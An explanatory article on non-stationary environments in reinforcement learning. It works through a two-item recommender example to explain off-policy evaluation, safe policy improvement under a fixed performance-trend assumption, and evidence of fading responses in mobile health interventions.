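# Non-stationarity in deployed reinforcement learning, and why performance does not follow a fixed trend

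## Policies, performance and the assumption of an unchanging environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Engineers use it to recommend products, adjust insulin doses, control robots and decide when a phone should send a health reminder. Most of its methods assume stationarity, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of consequences. Non-stationarity is the failure of that assumption. For example, customers' tastes shift, demand changes with the seasons, and a patient's response to insulin drifts over months. A system that did well on last year's records may therefore do badly next year.

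How much a changing environment matters depends on the application. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, and its developers then deployed it as a fixed controller because the game stayed essentially the same from race to race. By contrast, HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity, has gone through four deployments, first to sedentary adults in the American Midwest and most recently to adults with obesity in the Southwest. Responses to the same message can change with each new population and each change in technology.

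### A recommender with two items

In a simple example, a website shows each visitor one of two items, A or B, and the agent is the program that chooses. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is the information that describes the current situation, such as whether the visitor is new or returning. It takes an action (show A or show B), receives a reward (1 for a click, 0 otherwise) and moves to the next state as the visitor opens another page or leaves. An episode is a bounded run of these steps, in this case one visit. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Show everyone A with probability 0.8" and "show A to new visitors and B to returning ones" are both policies.

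A visit of several pages brings several rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count towards the episode's total, its return:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a click on the first page adds 1 to the return and a click on the fourth adds 0.9³, or about 0.73. Gazi and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. Under that interpretation, a visit lasts 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps on average.

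A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these parts into one mathematical object: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward distribution R, the discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history adds no information about what comes next. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an MDP as stationary if the joint distribution of next state and reward, given state and action, stays the same over time. On the website, a returning visitor who sees item A would then be as likely to click in June as in January.

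In a stationary MDP with discounting, some fixed policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, so it makes sense to learn one policy and keep it. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) points out that this result fails once the transition function P and reward function R depend on time. The best policy then generally has to change over time too.

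*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) models a non-stationary environment as a sequence of stationary processes M₁, M₂, M₃, …, where episode i takes place in Mᵢ. The states, actions, discount factor and starting distribution stay the same, while the transitions and rewards may differ between episodes. The performance of a policy π in episode i, written ρ(π, i), is its average return in Mᵢ, and its performance trend is the sequence ρ(π, 1), ρ(π, 2), …. In a stationary environment, this trend is flat for every policy. The paper also assumes that change is exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions do not affect the sequence of processes. This excludes cases such as a recommender that alters its own users' tastes.

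### Judging a new policy from old logs

Suppose the website's existing policy, the baseline, shows A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and a candidate policy reverses these proportions. A live trial would show how well the candidate performs, but trials cost money and, in medicine, may be unethical. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the candidate's performance from logs collected under the baseline.

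Estimating the candidate's performance directly from the raw data gives the wrong answer, because the logs contain far more showings of A than the candidate would have produced. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each logged reward by the probability of the logged action under the candidate divided by its probability under the baseline. This ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. Each click on B counts four times because the candidate would have shown B four times as often.

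Let every visit consist of one recommendation, and let the log cover 500 visits over five months. The baseline showed A 400 times and got 120 clicks; it showed B 100 times and got 50. Its own click rate was therefore 170/500 = 0.34. The estimate for the candidate is

(120 × 0.25 + 50 × 4) / 500 = 230/500 = 0.46.

A direct calculation agrees: A earned clicks 30% of the time and B 50%, and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46.

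Longer episodes make the method less reliable because the weight on each reward is the product of the ratios for all the actions up to that point. If the baseline happened to show B three times in a row during a visit, the third reward gets a weight of 4³ = 64, and a few such visits can dominate the estimate. The baseline must also have given every relevant action some probability, since a log in which B was never shown contains no evidence about B. Finally, the method needs the true action probabilities. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues warn that estimating them afterward may introduce bias and lead to more unsafe updates.

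When these conditions hold, the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for the episodes that produced the log. The catch is in that last phrase. Here is the same log month by month, with 80 showings of A and 20 of B in each month:

| Month | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Baseline | Candidate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 14 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 24 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
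| 4 | 24 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 24 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If item B's click rate falls by another ten points in month 6, to 20%, the candidate will earn 0.22 and the baseline 0.28. The pooled comparison, 0.46 for the candidate against 0.34 for the baseline, was a good estimate of which policy would have done better over the past five months, but it would favour the wrong policy for month 6. More data from the same five months would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

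Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, criticize standard estimators in general for valuing a policy as if it had run in the past, because practitioners then use that value as a forecast. The problem arises even without a new policy. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, note that the average of a policy's own observed returns may be a poor guide to its future returns. Forecasting with an average extends a horizontal line through past performance, while the fixed-trend assumption extends a curve.

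### The safety condition

"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this literature. An update is safe if it leaves the system performing no worse than before, and Chandak, Jordan and colleagues turn that into a requirement on the algorithm that proposes updates:

Pr( ρ(alg(D), k + δ) ≥ ρ(π_safe, k + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α

D is the log of episodes 1 to k, alg(D) is the policy the algorithm returns from that log, and π_safe is the baseline. The condition is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the returned policy does no worse than the baseline in episode k + δ, which is δ episodes in the future. Returning a worse policy is a safety violation. With α = 0.05, if the website's history could be repeated many times, at most one repetition in twenty should end in a safety violation.

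The safety condition compares a candidate policy with a baseline whose performance also changes. In the table, the baseline falls from 0.38 to 0.30, so a safety decision needs a forecast for both policies, and an update can satisfy the condition while performance gets steadily worse. An algorithm that never updates the policy always satisfies the condition, so a low violation rate means little unless improvement is also reported. Because the condition concerns expected return, a dosing policy could meet it and still give one patient a bad day. The condition also covers only the specified episode. Approving the candidate for month 4 would have been right, since its 0.38 exceeded the baseline's 0.32, but it would have been wrong to leave it in place until month 6.

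A change in the environment threatens the condition when it alters the gap between the baseline and the candidate, but not all changes do. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo (2023) simulated a choice between two options whose average rewards shared one fast-moving component and also had slower components of their own. (A bandit is a decision problem with one step per episode, like the website above.) Over 1,000 periods, the rewards of both options varied widely, but the better option changed only five times, and the performance of the learning algorithms they tested depended only on the slow components. Similarly, a holiday that raises the baseline and the candidate by the same amount does not change their ranking.

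If the environment can change arbitrarily, an algorithm that makes real updates cannot satisfy the condition. Any policy's performance in episode k + δ could then be anything from the worst possible to the best, regardless of what the log contains. Every guarantee therefore depends on some assumption that limits how the environment changes.

### Noise, hidden variables and changing learners

Random noise can look like change. An item shown 20 times a month with a constant click rate of 50% will get between 6 and 14 clicks in about 96% of months. Every count for B in the table falls in that range, so only their steady downward order suggests a real decline.

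Noise can be hard to distinguish from change. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, give an example with two actions. The first pays off with probability 0.8 at every step. The second has a success rate that is redrawn before each step, as 0 or 1 with equal chance. If that rate is treated as the reward distribution, the problem is non-stationary, since the rate changes half the time. But the second action's payoffs are indistinguishable from flips of a fair coin, which is stationary. The usual definition, under which a bandit is non-stationary if its reward distribution changes, therefore allows both classifications. Liu and colleagues propose a definition that depends only on what an agent could experience, so that two indistinguishable problems always get the same label.

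An observer who could see each redrawn rate would earn 0.9 per step on average. A real agent can't predict the next rate from past draws, so the best it can do is take the first action every time and earn 0.8. Compared with the observer, this agent appears to lose 0.1 per step even though it is acting optimally. Tracking the rate is worthwhile only when each change lasts long enough to learn from. If the rate changed only once every few hundred steps, for example, recent payoffs would help the agent estimate its current value.

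Statisticians use "stationary" differently, which causes some confusion. In time-series analysis, a process is stationary if stretches of the same length have the same distribution wherever they begin. A click rate that varies randomly around 30%, under probabilistic rules that never change, can be stationary in this sense, but it counts as non-stationary in reinforcement learning because today's rate differs from last month's.

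A hidden state variable can also make an environment look non-stationary. For example, some visitors may be buying gifts, and the website may have no way to identify them. The environment is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state, and the data can look non-stationary to the agent even if the POMDP is stationary. The effect on performance depends on how the hidden variable behaves across episodes. If the chance of a gift buyer is the same on every visit, ρ(π, i) averages over both kinds of visitor and stays flat, but it changes if gift buyers become more common towards December. *Forager* (2026), a testbed for agents that never stop learning, describes a common way to build environments with this kind of change, which is to switch between a finite set of reward functions every so many steps. It classes this as partial observability because the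 agent cannot see what drives the switching.

The learner can also cause non-stationarity. If the website's algorithm gradually shifts from A to B, the logged click rate will change even if visitors respond to each item as before. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list three such effects in stationary environments. A changing policy reaches different states, it changes what those states are worth, and many algorithms train on targets computed from their own evolving estimates. *Plasticine* (2025), a framework for studying how networks lose the ability to learn, accordingly starts its series of increasingly non-stationary tests with ordinary training on an unchanging task. These effects can do lasting harm. In an image-classification experiment, Igl and colleagues corrupted or restricted the training data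 for the first 1,000 passes, and accuracy on new images remained lower after 1,500 further passes on clean data. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues nonetheless set this drift aside as an artefact of the algorithm. The definition of performance supports them, because ρ(π, i) stays constant when π is fixed and the environment is stationary.

### Adding the date to the state

A standard objection to treating non-stationarity as a separate problem is that if rewards depend on the date, the date can be included in the state. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2020) gives the formal construction. If a process has transitions and rewards that depend on the state s, the action a and the time t, it can be redefined with a larger state [s, t], whose rules never change. "Returning visitor in March" and "returning visitor in December" become two different states of one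 stationary process, and the original process looked non-stationary only because its state was incomplete. Any other missing variable can be added in the same way. In the limit, the state can be the entire history, which always satisfies the Markov condition.

The objection is correct for variables that recur and that the system can observe. Min and Russo recommend this treatment for predictable differences, such as those between day and night. Once the website records the hour, an evening visit is a state the system has encountered many times.

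The date, however, never recurs, and an agent in an MDP learns by returning to states and seeing what happens. Lecarpentier and Rachelson observe that adding time to the state is trivial when the agent can replay the same process from an earlier date, but that an agent with a single history cannot explore along the time axis. At the end of month 5, the website has data on states dated 1 to 5 but none on states dated 6. Shimizu and colleagues model this by assigning zero probability to any observation later than the end of the log.

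Chandak, Shankar and colleagues consider the broadest form of the objection, which treats all the episodes as one endless episode of a single huge POMDP. Methods for endless tasks exist, but they generally rely on ergodicity, which implies that the agent can always get back to every state. This does not hold in their example, a system that learns treatment policies from decades of public health records, because nobody can revisit past years. Khetarpal and colleagues find the hidden-state view useful for theory, but they also concede that a process with arbitrary change remains hard to handle after the conversion, since solving it may require an unlimited history.

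The date stands in for variables that change over time, such as the patient's insulin sensitivity or the visitor's interests, which logs often do not record. Even if logs did record them, forecasting performance from these variables instead of the date would require assumptions about how they will change and about how performance depends on values that have not yet occurred. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues argue that these two assumptions can often be replaced with one about how performance changes over time.

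Calendar features can partly solve this problem, because a log that doesn't include next Wednesday still includes earlier Wednesdays. Shimizu and colleagues split the expected reward into a part that depends on a feature such as the weekday or the season and a remainder that depends on the exact time. They estimate the first part by reweighting the log towards dates that share the target date's feature, and use a regression model for the remainder. The estimate is off to the extent that the regression misjudges how the target date differs from those past dates. That error may be small for a website whose visitors behave differently at weekends. The decline of item B is harder to predict. Its click rate fell from 70% to 30% without returning to an earlier level, so the weekday explains none of the fall, and the forecast for month 6 depends entirely on the regression.

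## The assumption that performance follows a fixed trend

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The website's log ends in month 5 and is compatible with any click rate for item B in month 6. If the rate falls to 20%, as in the earlier example, switching to the candidate is a safety violation. If B becomes fashionable instead and its rate jumps to 90%, the candidate earns 0.78 and the baseline earns 0.42.

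These two scenarios share the same first five months, so any log is equally likely in both. An algorithm that uses only the log must therefore deploy the candidate with the same probability p in both. If B's rate falls, every deployment is a violation, so a 95% safety level requires p to be at most 0.05. The algorithm must therefore also reject the candidate at least 95% of the time if B becomes fashionable, even though the candidate would nearly double the click rate.

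The same reasoning applies to any log, however long, so an algorithm that has to be safe under arbitrary change can hardly ever update. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues see little hope of finding a good policy for the next episode under such conditions (*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, 2020). An assumption about how the environment changes helps by ruling out some futures, but it does harm if one of those futures occurs.

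### A limit on change per episode

A natural assumption is that the environment changes only a little from one episode to the next. Several groups, including Lecarpentier and Rachelson, have assumed a limit on this change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues worked out what such a limit implies for performance.

Their version has two parts. For each state and action, take the probability of every possible next state, note how much it changes between neighbouring episodes, and add up the absolute changes. The total may not exceed ε_P. If a visitor's chance of opening another page rises from 0.60 to 0.61 and the chance of leaving falls from 0.40 to 0.39, the total is 0.02. The second limit, ε_R, applies to the change in the expected reward of each action in each state. Rewards themselves lie between −R_max and R_max. For any policy π, it follows that

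|ρ(π, k) − ρ(π, k + δ)| ≤ δ [ γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ) ]

The proof begins with two neighbouring episodes. Let d(s) be the share of discounted time the policy spends in state s. Performance equals the average reward per step, weighted by d, times the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ). The average reward can change because rewards change in the states the policy visits, which contributes at most ε_R. It can also change because the policy visits different states, which contributes at most R_max times the total change in d. A changed transition at one step affects the states at all later steps, and the discounted sum of these effects, γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), limits the total change in d to γε_P/(1 − γ). Multiplying both contributions by 1/(1 − γ) gives the expression in brackets. Adding the differences across δ pairs of neighbouring episodes gives the factor δ.

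Long episodes make this bound very large. With γ = 0.99 (about 100 effective steps), R_max = 1, ε_R = 0 and ε_P = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01² = 9.9 per episode, even though at most 0.05% of the probability moves to different next states between episodes. Returns can only lie between −100 and 100, so they can't change by more than 200. After 21 episodes the bound is 207.9, so it no longer rules out any change.

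Part of the problem could be that the proof gives a looser bound than necessary. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues give an example in which the bound holds with equality, but it sets γ = 0, which removes the transition term. A machine that can break down tests the bound with that term included. It earns 1 per step while it works and −1 per step for the rest of the episode once it breaks, so its return is 100 if it never breaks. If the chance of a breakdown rises from 0 to 0.0005 per step, the most that ε_P = 0.001 permits, the expected return falls to about 90.6. This loss of 9.4 is close to the bound of 9.9. If the chance keeps rising by the same amount for 21 episodes, the expected return drops to about −2. The total loss is then 102, about half the 208 that the bound allows, but still large.

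The bound is more useful for short episodes. When each website visit consists of one recommendation, only the reward term matters. If no click rate can move by more than ten points a month, then no policy's performance can move by more than 0.10, and the candidate is certain to win next month if it leads by more than 0.20 now. In month 1 it leads by 0.24, so an update for month 2 would correctly pass. In month 2 it leads by 0.18, so an update for month 3 would fail, even though the candidate goes on to win by 0.12. The bound also doesn't depend on the direction of past changes, so even after four consecutive ten-point falls in B's click rate, it allows for a ten-point rise as much as another fall.

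Other researchers assume that they can observe or predict the cause of the change. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that a parameter fully describes the change and that the agent observes a noisy version of this parameter after each episode. The algorithm forecasts the parameter's next value from recent observations, builds a model of the next environment and optimizes a policy in that model. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-Ahead Information* relies on outside predictions, such as forecasts of renewable generation and electricity demand. For something like a patient's insulin sensitivity, both the observations and the outside predictions may be missing.

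### The fixed-trend assumption

The fixed-trend assumption is about performance itself. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues argue that performance often changes more regularly than the bound allows. Their examples are the effect of a medical treatment, the usefulness of recommendations, and the quality of a robot's controller as its battery and motors age.

Their formal statement allows for chance in the environment, since a rainy day may bring different visitors from a sunny one. Let ρ(π, Mᵢ) be the policy's performance in the environment that actually occurs in episode i, and ρ(π, i) its average over the environments that could have occurred. The assumption is that for every policy π there are coefficients w such that

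ρ(π, Mᵢ) = φ(i)w + ξᵢ, for every episode i from 1 to k + δ,

where the noise terms ξᵢ have mean zero and are independent of one another. Averaging removes the noise and leaves ρ(π, i) = φ(i)w.

Here φ(i) is a row containing the values of the d basis functions at episode i, and w is a column of d coefficients. Their product is a weighted sum of fixed curves. For a straight line, φ(i) = (1, i), and w contains the intercept and the slope. Engineers choose φ beforehand and use it for all policies, while w is unknown and can differ between policies.

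To make a forecast, the method estimates the policy's performance in each past episode by importance sampling. It then finds the coefficients by least squares and evaluates the curve at episode k + δ. The forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates, with weights that depend only on φ and the episode numbers. When a straight line through months 1 to 5 forecasts month 6, the weights are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues point out that the negative weights allow the method to favour a policy that started badly and has been improving.

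Stationarity is the special case φ(i) = 1, where the fitted curve can only be a horizontal line. Each month then has a weight of 0.2, and the forecasts are the averages from the pooled comparison, 0.46 for the candidate and 0.34 for the baseline. The sloped line forecasts 0.22 for the candidate and 0.28 for the baseline, which are the correct values if B's decline continues.

If the environment is stationary, a forecast from a fitted trend is still correct on average. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues proved this for ordinary least squares with any basis that includes a constant, as long as the past estimates are independent. But fitting a trend makes the forecast noisier. If the monthly estimates are equally precise, the straight-line forecast for month 6 has 5.5 times the variance of the plain average.

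### Fourier curves and the scale of time

A straight line cannot describe click rates for long. By month 9 it would forecast a click rate of −0.02 for the candidate, which is impossible. Both 2020 papers therefore use a Fourier basis, which consists of a constant and the waves sin(2πnx) and cos(2πnx) for n from 1 up to a chosen limit. In a simulated recommender whose rewards followed seasonal cycles, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues found that Fourier and polynomial bases were flexible enough and that a linear basis did poorly.

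Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues divide each episode number by k + δ, so that the input x runs from just above 0 to 1 at the furthest forecast episode. If x were the raw episode number, each of these sines would be 0 and each cosine 1, so all the basis functions would be constant and the method could represent only a flat trend. They also drop the sines, which halves the number of coefficients, on the grounds that time is always positive here.

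The frequencies in their printed formula also need to be halved, from cos(2πnx) to cos(πnx). Since cos(2πnx) has the same value at x and at 1 − x, the printed cosines alone can produce only curves that are symmetric about the middle of the period. Fitting them to the candidate's steady decline gives a flat line at 0.46. If the sines are kept, every function in the basis still has the same value at x = 0, the start of the log, and x = 1, the target episode. With enough terms, the half-frequency cosines can approximate any continuous curve between x = 0 and x = 1 without sines.

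The choice of basis changes the forecasts for month 6:

| Basis functions | Candidate | Baseline | Policy with higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.34 | Candidate |
| 1, i | 0.22 | 0.28 | Baseline |
| 1, cos(πi/6) | 0.28 | 0.30 | Baseline |

### The curve lies in the chosen family

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues regard this as their strongest requirement. They defend it by noting that the basis φ is generic, that Fourier curves can follow many kinds of trends, and that analysts in digital marketing and economic policy already rely on similar forecasts. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper remarked that the basis appeared to be known in advance. The method does require this, and the authors concede that practitioners may not have a suitable basis.

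Another reviewer had no good intuition for what the assumption means for transitions and rewards, and wondered whether it was related to a limit on change. Neither condition implies the other. A click rate that takes a small random step up or down each month stays within a limit on change but doesn't follow a fixed curve. Performance that follows a fixed curve, such as a steep sine wave, can still change a great deal between episodes.

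In one-step episodes, any website policy's performance is a weighted average of the two click rates, so if both rates lie in the family, every policy's performance does too. This reasoning fails for longer episodes. If each page earns r and the visitor continues with probability p, the expected return is r/(1 − γp). When p follows a sine wave over the months, this expression is not a finite sum of sines and cosines. Even a regular change in the environment can therefore produce a performance trend outside the family, which the fitted curve only roughly approximates.

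Adding more curves reduces this misfit, but Chandak, Shankar and colleagues found that too many Fourier terms fitted the noise in the log and extrapolated poorly, while too few gave biased forecasts. They compared several settings and used five terms. Because the method stretches the terms over the whole period, using only a few also misses fast cycles. With a constant and four cosines of the form cos(πnx), spread over 1,000 daily episodes, the fastest cosine takes 500 days to complete a cycle, so the fitted curve cannot follow a weekly pattern.

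Past data can show that a family of curves is too small, because the errors around the fitted curve will follow a pattern. For example, if performance has a weekly cycle that the family can't represent, the errors might be positive every weekend.

### The coefficients stay the same

The same coefficients must describe both the log and the target episode. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that performance must therefore have some global structure, such as periodicity, because the number of coefficients is fixed while the log can grow indefinitely. For example, the same few coefficients would have to describe a shopper's taste over the past month and over ten years.

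They suggest relaxing this with autoregressive models, which predict the next value from recent values instead of from the date. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues take this route. They assume "higher-order stationarity", meaning that performance may change but the rule by which it changes stays the same. A sine wave y with a constant angle ω between episodes, for example, follows the rule

yᵢ₊₁ = 2cos(ω)yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁.

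The rule needs two past values because the wave passes through the same level on its way up and on its way down. If performance suddenly shifts, an autoregressive model can continue from the new level, while a fixed curve keeps predicting the old path. The autoregressive model still assumes that its rule will hold in the future, but this is a weaker assumption than a fixed trend.

Engineers can check whether the coefficients were constant in the past by fitting the curve to early episodes and forecasting later ones. A line through the candidate's performance in months 1 to 3 predicts months 4 and 5 exactly. Its forecast for month 6 would still be wrong if the seller improved item B and the item's click rate recovered.

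### There are no jumps

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues assume that transitions and rewards change smoothly enough that no policy's performance jumps abruptly. They consider this reasonable for many practical problems, where change has some underlying structure. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues give as exceptions a robot that suffers physical damage, receives better sensors or faces a completely new task. They warn that their method may not be safe when the trend contains jumps.

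Fitting a smooth curve to performance can make a sudden drop look like a gradual decline. Suppose a policy earns 0.50 in each of its first three months. A website redesign then permanently lowers its click rate, and it earns 0.30 in each of the next two months. A straight line fitted to all five months forecasts 0.24 for month 6, although performance has already settled at 0.30.

Past jumps in performance show up in the log, at least if they are large compared with the noise. If they follow a regular pattern, a model can forecast the next one. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues illustrate this with performance that moves repeatedly between a few levels. But they also describe an industrial motor whose wear does not affect performance until it breaks, so no forecast from its performance record could warn of the failure. A temperature or vibration sensor might, but its readings are not part of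 the performance trend.

### Noise is independent between episodes

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues describe their noise assumptions as unrestrictive. The noise distribution can be unknown and can differ from one episode to the next. But they exclude autocorrelation, so an unusually good or bad episode must not make the next one more likely to be unusual in the same direction.

Many ordinary events push results away from the trend for several days in a row. A patient's infection may raise blood glucose for a week, and a news story may lift a product's click rate for ten days. If such a run falls near the end of the log, the fitted curve may bend towards it and project a temporary effect into the future. This correlation between nearby days, called autocorrelation, also makes a log less informative than its length suggests. If each day's deviation has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous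 day's, and this correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, then 900 days determine an average level about as precisely as 100 independent days would.

This premise is the easiest to check because engineers can calculate the correlation between successive errors around the fitted curve. The result can be ambiguous, because a curve that is too simple also leaves runs of errors with the same sign. Adding more basis functions may remove the runs, but it may do so by fitting a temporary disturbance as part of the trend.

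The learning system itself can make performance estimates depend on one another. Importance sampling gives independent estimates if one fixed policy collected all the data and the environment adds no correlation. But a system that updates itself uses earlier episodes to choose each new policy, so the estimates are no longer independent. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues expect their results for stationary environments to hold in this case too, but they did not prove it.

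### The system's actions do not cause the change

Both 2020 papers restrict their methods to exogenous change. Engineers can therefore treat the sequence of environments as given and ask how a candidate would have performed in each past episode. The restriction also means that deploying the candidate does not alter the curve they have fitted.

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues show how this assumption can fail with the example of a robot that performs one task a day. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and reduces later returns from both. Suppose each day of running cuts future returns by 1%. On any given day, running still earns 25% more than walking, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will always select running. After 23 days of running, the robot earns about 7.9 a day, less than the 8 it would earn if it had always walked.

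In one simulation, a robot followed a policy that mostly walked for 2,000 episodes, then switched to one that ran more often. The new policy's performance declined slowly over the logged period and faster after deployment. A curve that fit the logged trend perfectly could still overestimate future performance, because the old policy's gentler behaviour had produced that trend.

A log can reveal this kind of change if the baseline varied its actions. Engineers can then compare the days that followed running with the days that followed walking. If the robot only walked, the log contains no evidence about the effects of running.

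### What a good fit can establish

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues recommend goodness-of-fit tests, which show whether the errors around a fitted curve are larger or more regular than noise should produce. Practitioners could use these tests to check the assumption of a fixed trend before applying the method, or to choose between time-series models. A failed test is a good reason to reject a curve, but passing is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems, even when the future resembles the past.

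In the website example, B is shown 20 times a month, so the candidate's monthly estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. The fitted straight line and the fitted curve with one cosine differ by less than 0.01 in every logged month, so no test could distinguish them with so little data. But their forecasts for month 6 differ by 0.06, which is as large as the true gap between the candidate and the baseline if B's decline continues.

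A longer log would eventually separate these two curves, but it would still cover only episodes 1 to k. A test on those episodes cannot show that the coefficients will stay the same in episode k + δ or that no jump will occur before then. It also cannot check a policy's effect on the environment if the log contains none of the actions that would cause that effect.

Another reviewer of the paper by Chandak, Jordan and colleagues questioned how many real problems would satisfy its smoothness conditions, and whether adding a state variable would be enough for those that did. Adding one can be enough when the variable recurs, as the hour of the day does. It is hard to judge how many real problems qualify from the paper's experiments, because they all used simulators, and Chandak and colleagues caution that change in a simulator may not resemble change in the physical world. Better evidence would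 come from long logs of deployed systems. Researchers could fit curves to the logs up to successive dates and count how often the forecasts for later episodes held.

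## Changing user preferences, and changes the system causes

Over five months, item B's click rate on the example website fell from 70% to 30%. The item may have gone out of fashion, or visitors may have grown tired of it. The baseline, which showed A 80 times a month and B only 20, may also have led visitors to prefer A. The click rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct, although boredom is harder to reconcile with the fact that A's rate did not fall even though it was shown more often.

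The cause matters once the website switches to the candidate for month 6, because the candidate shows B 80 times a month. If fashion is responsible, B's click rate keeps falling by ten points a month and reaches 10% in month 7. If repetition is responsible, and every 20 showings lower the rate by ten points, the 80 showings in month 6 reduce it from 20% to zero. If the baseline's emphasis on A was responsible, the switch removes the cause and B's click rate may recover.

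Changes in fashion are exogenous because they would have happened under any policy. Habituation (the weakening of a response through repetition) and induced preference shift (recommendations changing what people want) are action-dependent. If all change is exogenous, the candidate policy has one expected performance in month 7. Action-dependent change makes the notation ρ(π, i) ambiguous because performance in month 7 also depends on which policy ran in month 6, so engineers have no single trend to fit a curve to.

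### Tastes that drift for outside reasons

Changes in user preferences that the system did not cause can alter the coefficients of a fitted trend, which are assumed to be constant. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, list societal changes, such as a new wave of a pandemic, among the reasons people's responses to health messages may vary over time. Such an event can start a trend that does not appear in the earlier log. Preferences also carry over from one day to the next, so consecutive deviations from a fitted curve tend to have the same sign, which violates the assumption of independent noise.

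It is hard to show that drift in a live service comes from outside the system, because the recommender has usually been running all along. The book site Goodreads is an exception, since it had no algorithmic recommendations for its first four to five years. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) followed Goodreads users before and after recommendations were introduced. After 2012, their activity became gradually less varied in genre, as one would expect if recommendations were narrowing what people read. But the study could not trace any specific effect to the recommender, and found the trends more consistent with longer user histories, a growing catalogue and evolving behaviour. This is weak evidence about services built around a feed, because recommendations are much less prominent on Goodreads than on many other platforms.

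### Responses that wear off

The clearest measurements of a fading response come from HeartSteps, the phone programme that encourages walking. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports a six-week trial with 44 adults. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to take a break from sitting, or nothing. The researchers compared step counts over the next 30 minutes.

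| Extra steps in the next 30 minutes | At the start | Average over the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Any suggestion | 167 (66%) | 35 (14%) |
| Walking suggestion | 271 (107%) | 59 (24%) |

The average effect of sending any suggestion narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the initial effects were significant (p < 0.01). Suggestions to take a break from sitting had no detectable effect.

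Because the suggestions were randomized, this is strong evidence that their effect faded. Bad weather would reduce walking whether or not the app had sent a suggestion, so it could not by itself explain why the difference shrank. However, the app sent suggestions at a steady rate, so the number of messages rose with time and the effects of the two are hard to separate. The novelty of the tracker may also have worn off.

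The forecast also depends heavily on the chosen curve. A straight line that starts at 167 steps and averages 35 over 42 days must end at −97, which would mean that suggestions made people walk less. An exponential decline with the same start and average halves about every six days and ends near 1.5. By day 84, the line is at −361 and the exponential is close to zero. Both curves use only two published figures, so neither is the measured curve, but the line is a poor choice for a response that is wearing off.

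In a master's thesis, Gotzian (2023) interprets the same programme differently. The immediate effect of suggestions shrank while participants' overall step counts stayed constant. Habituation explains the shrinking effect, and the thesis adds a second mechanism to explain the steady totals, in which participants internalize the message and start to walk without being told. In its simulations, the outcome depended on how responsive a person was and whether they had enough time to recover between notifications. If the effect shrank because people stopped paying attention, the app should send fewer messages so that their responsiveness can recover, but if they have formed a habit, the messages have already worked.

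A smaller study found a less regular pattern. In *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, Domin, Uslu and colleagues (2022) gave activity trackers to 18 adolescents in Luxembourg. After a baseline week without prompts, they received one personalized prompt each afternoon for three weeks. For each day, the researchers looked for the moment after 5 pm when heart rate shifted most clearly, then compared the hour before with the hour after. The average change was +1.1 beats per minute in the baseline week, +6.6 in week 1, +10.1 in week 2 and −2.4 in week 3. Only week 2 differed significantly from the baseline. A straight line through weeks 1 and 2 would have forecast about +14 for week 3, but the effect had disappeared by then.

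This is much weaker evidence than the HeartSteps trial. The study did not randomize the prompts, and each weekly average has a standard error of about three to four beats. It compared three weeks with the baseline on eight measures, without correcting for the number of tests. With 24 one-sided tests at the 5% level, about one should come out significant even if the app did nothing, so Domin and colleagues call their results preliminary.

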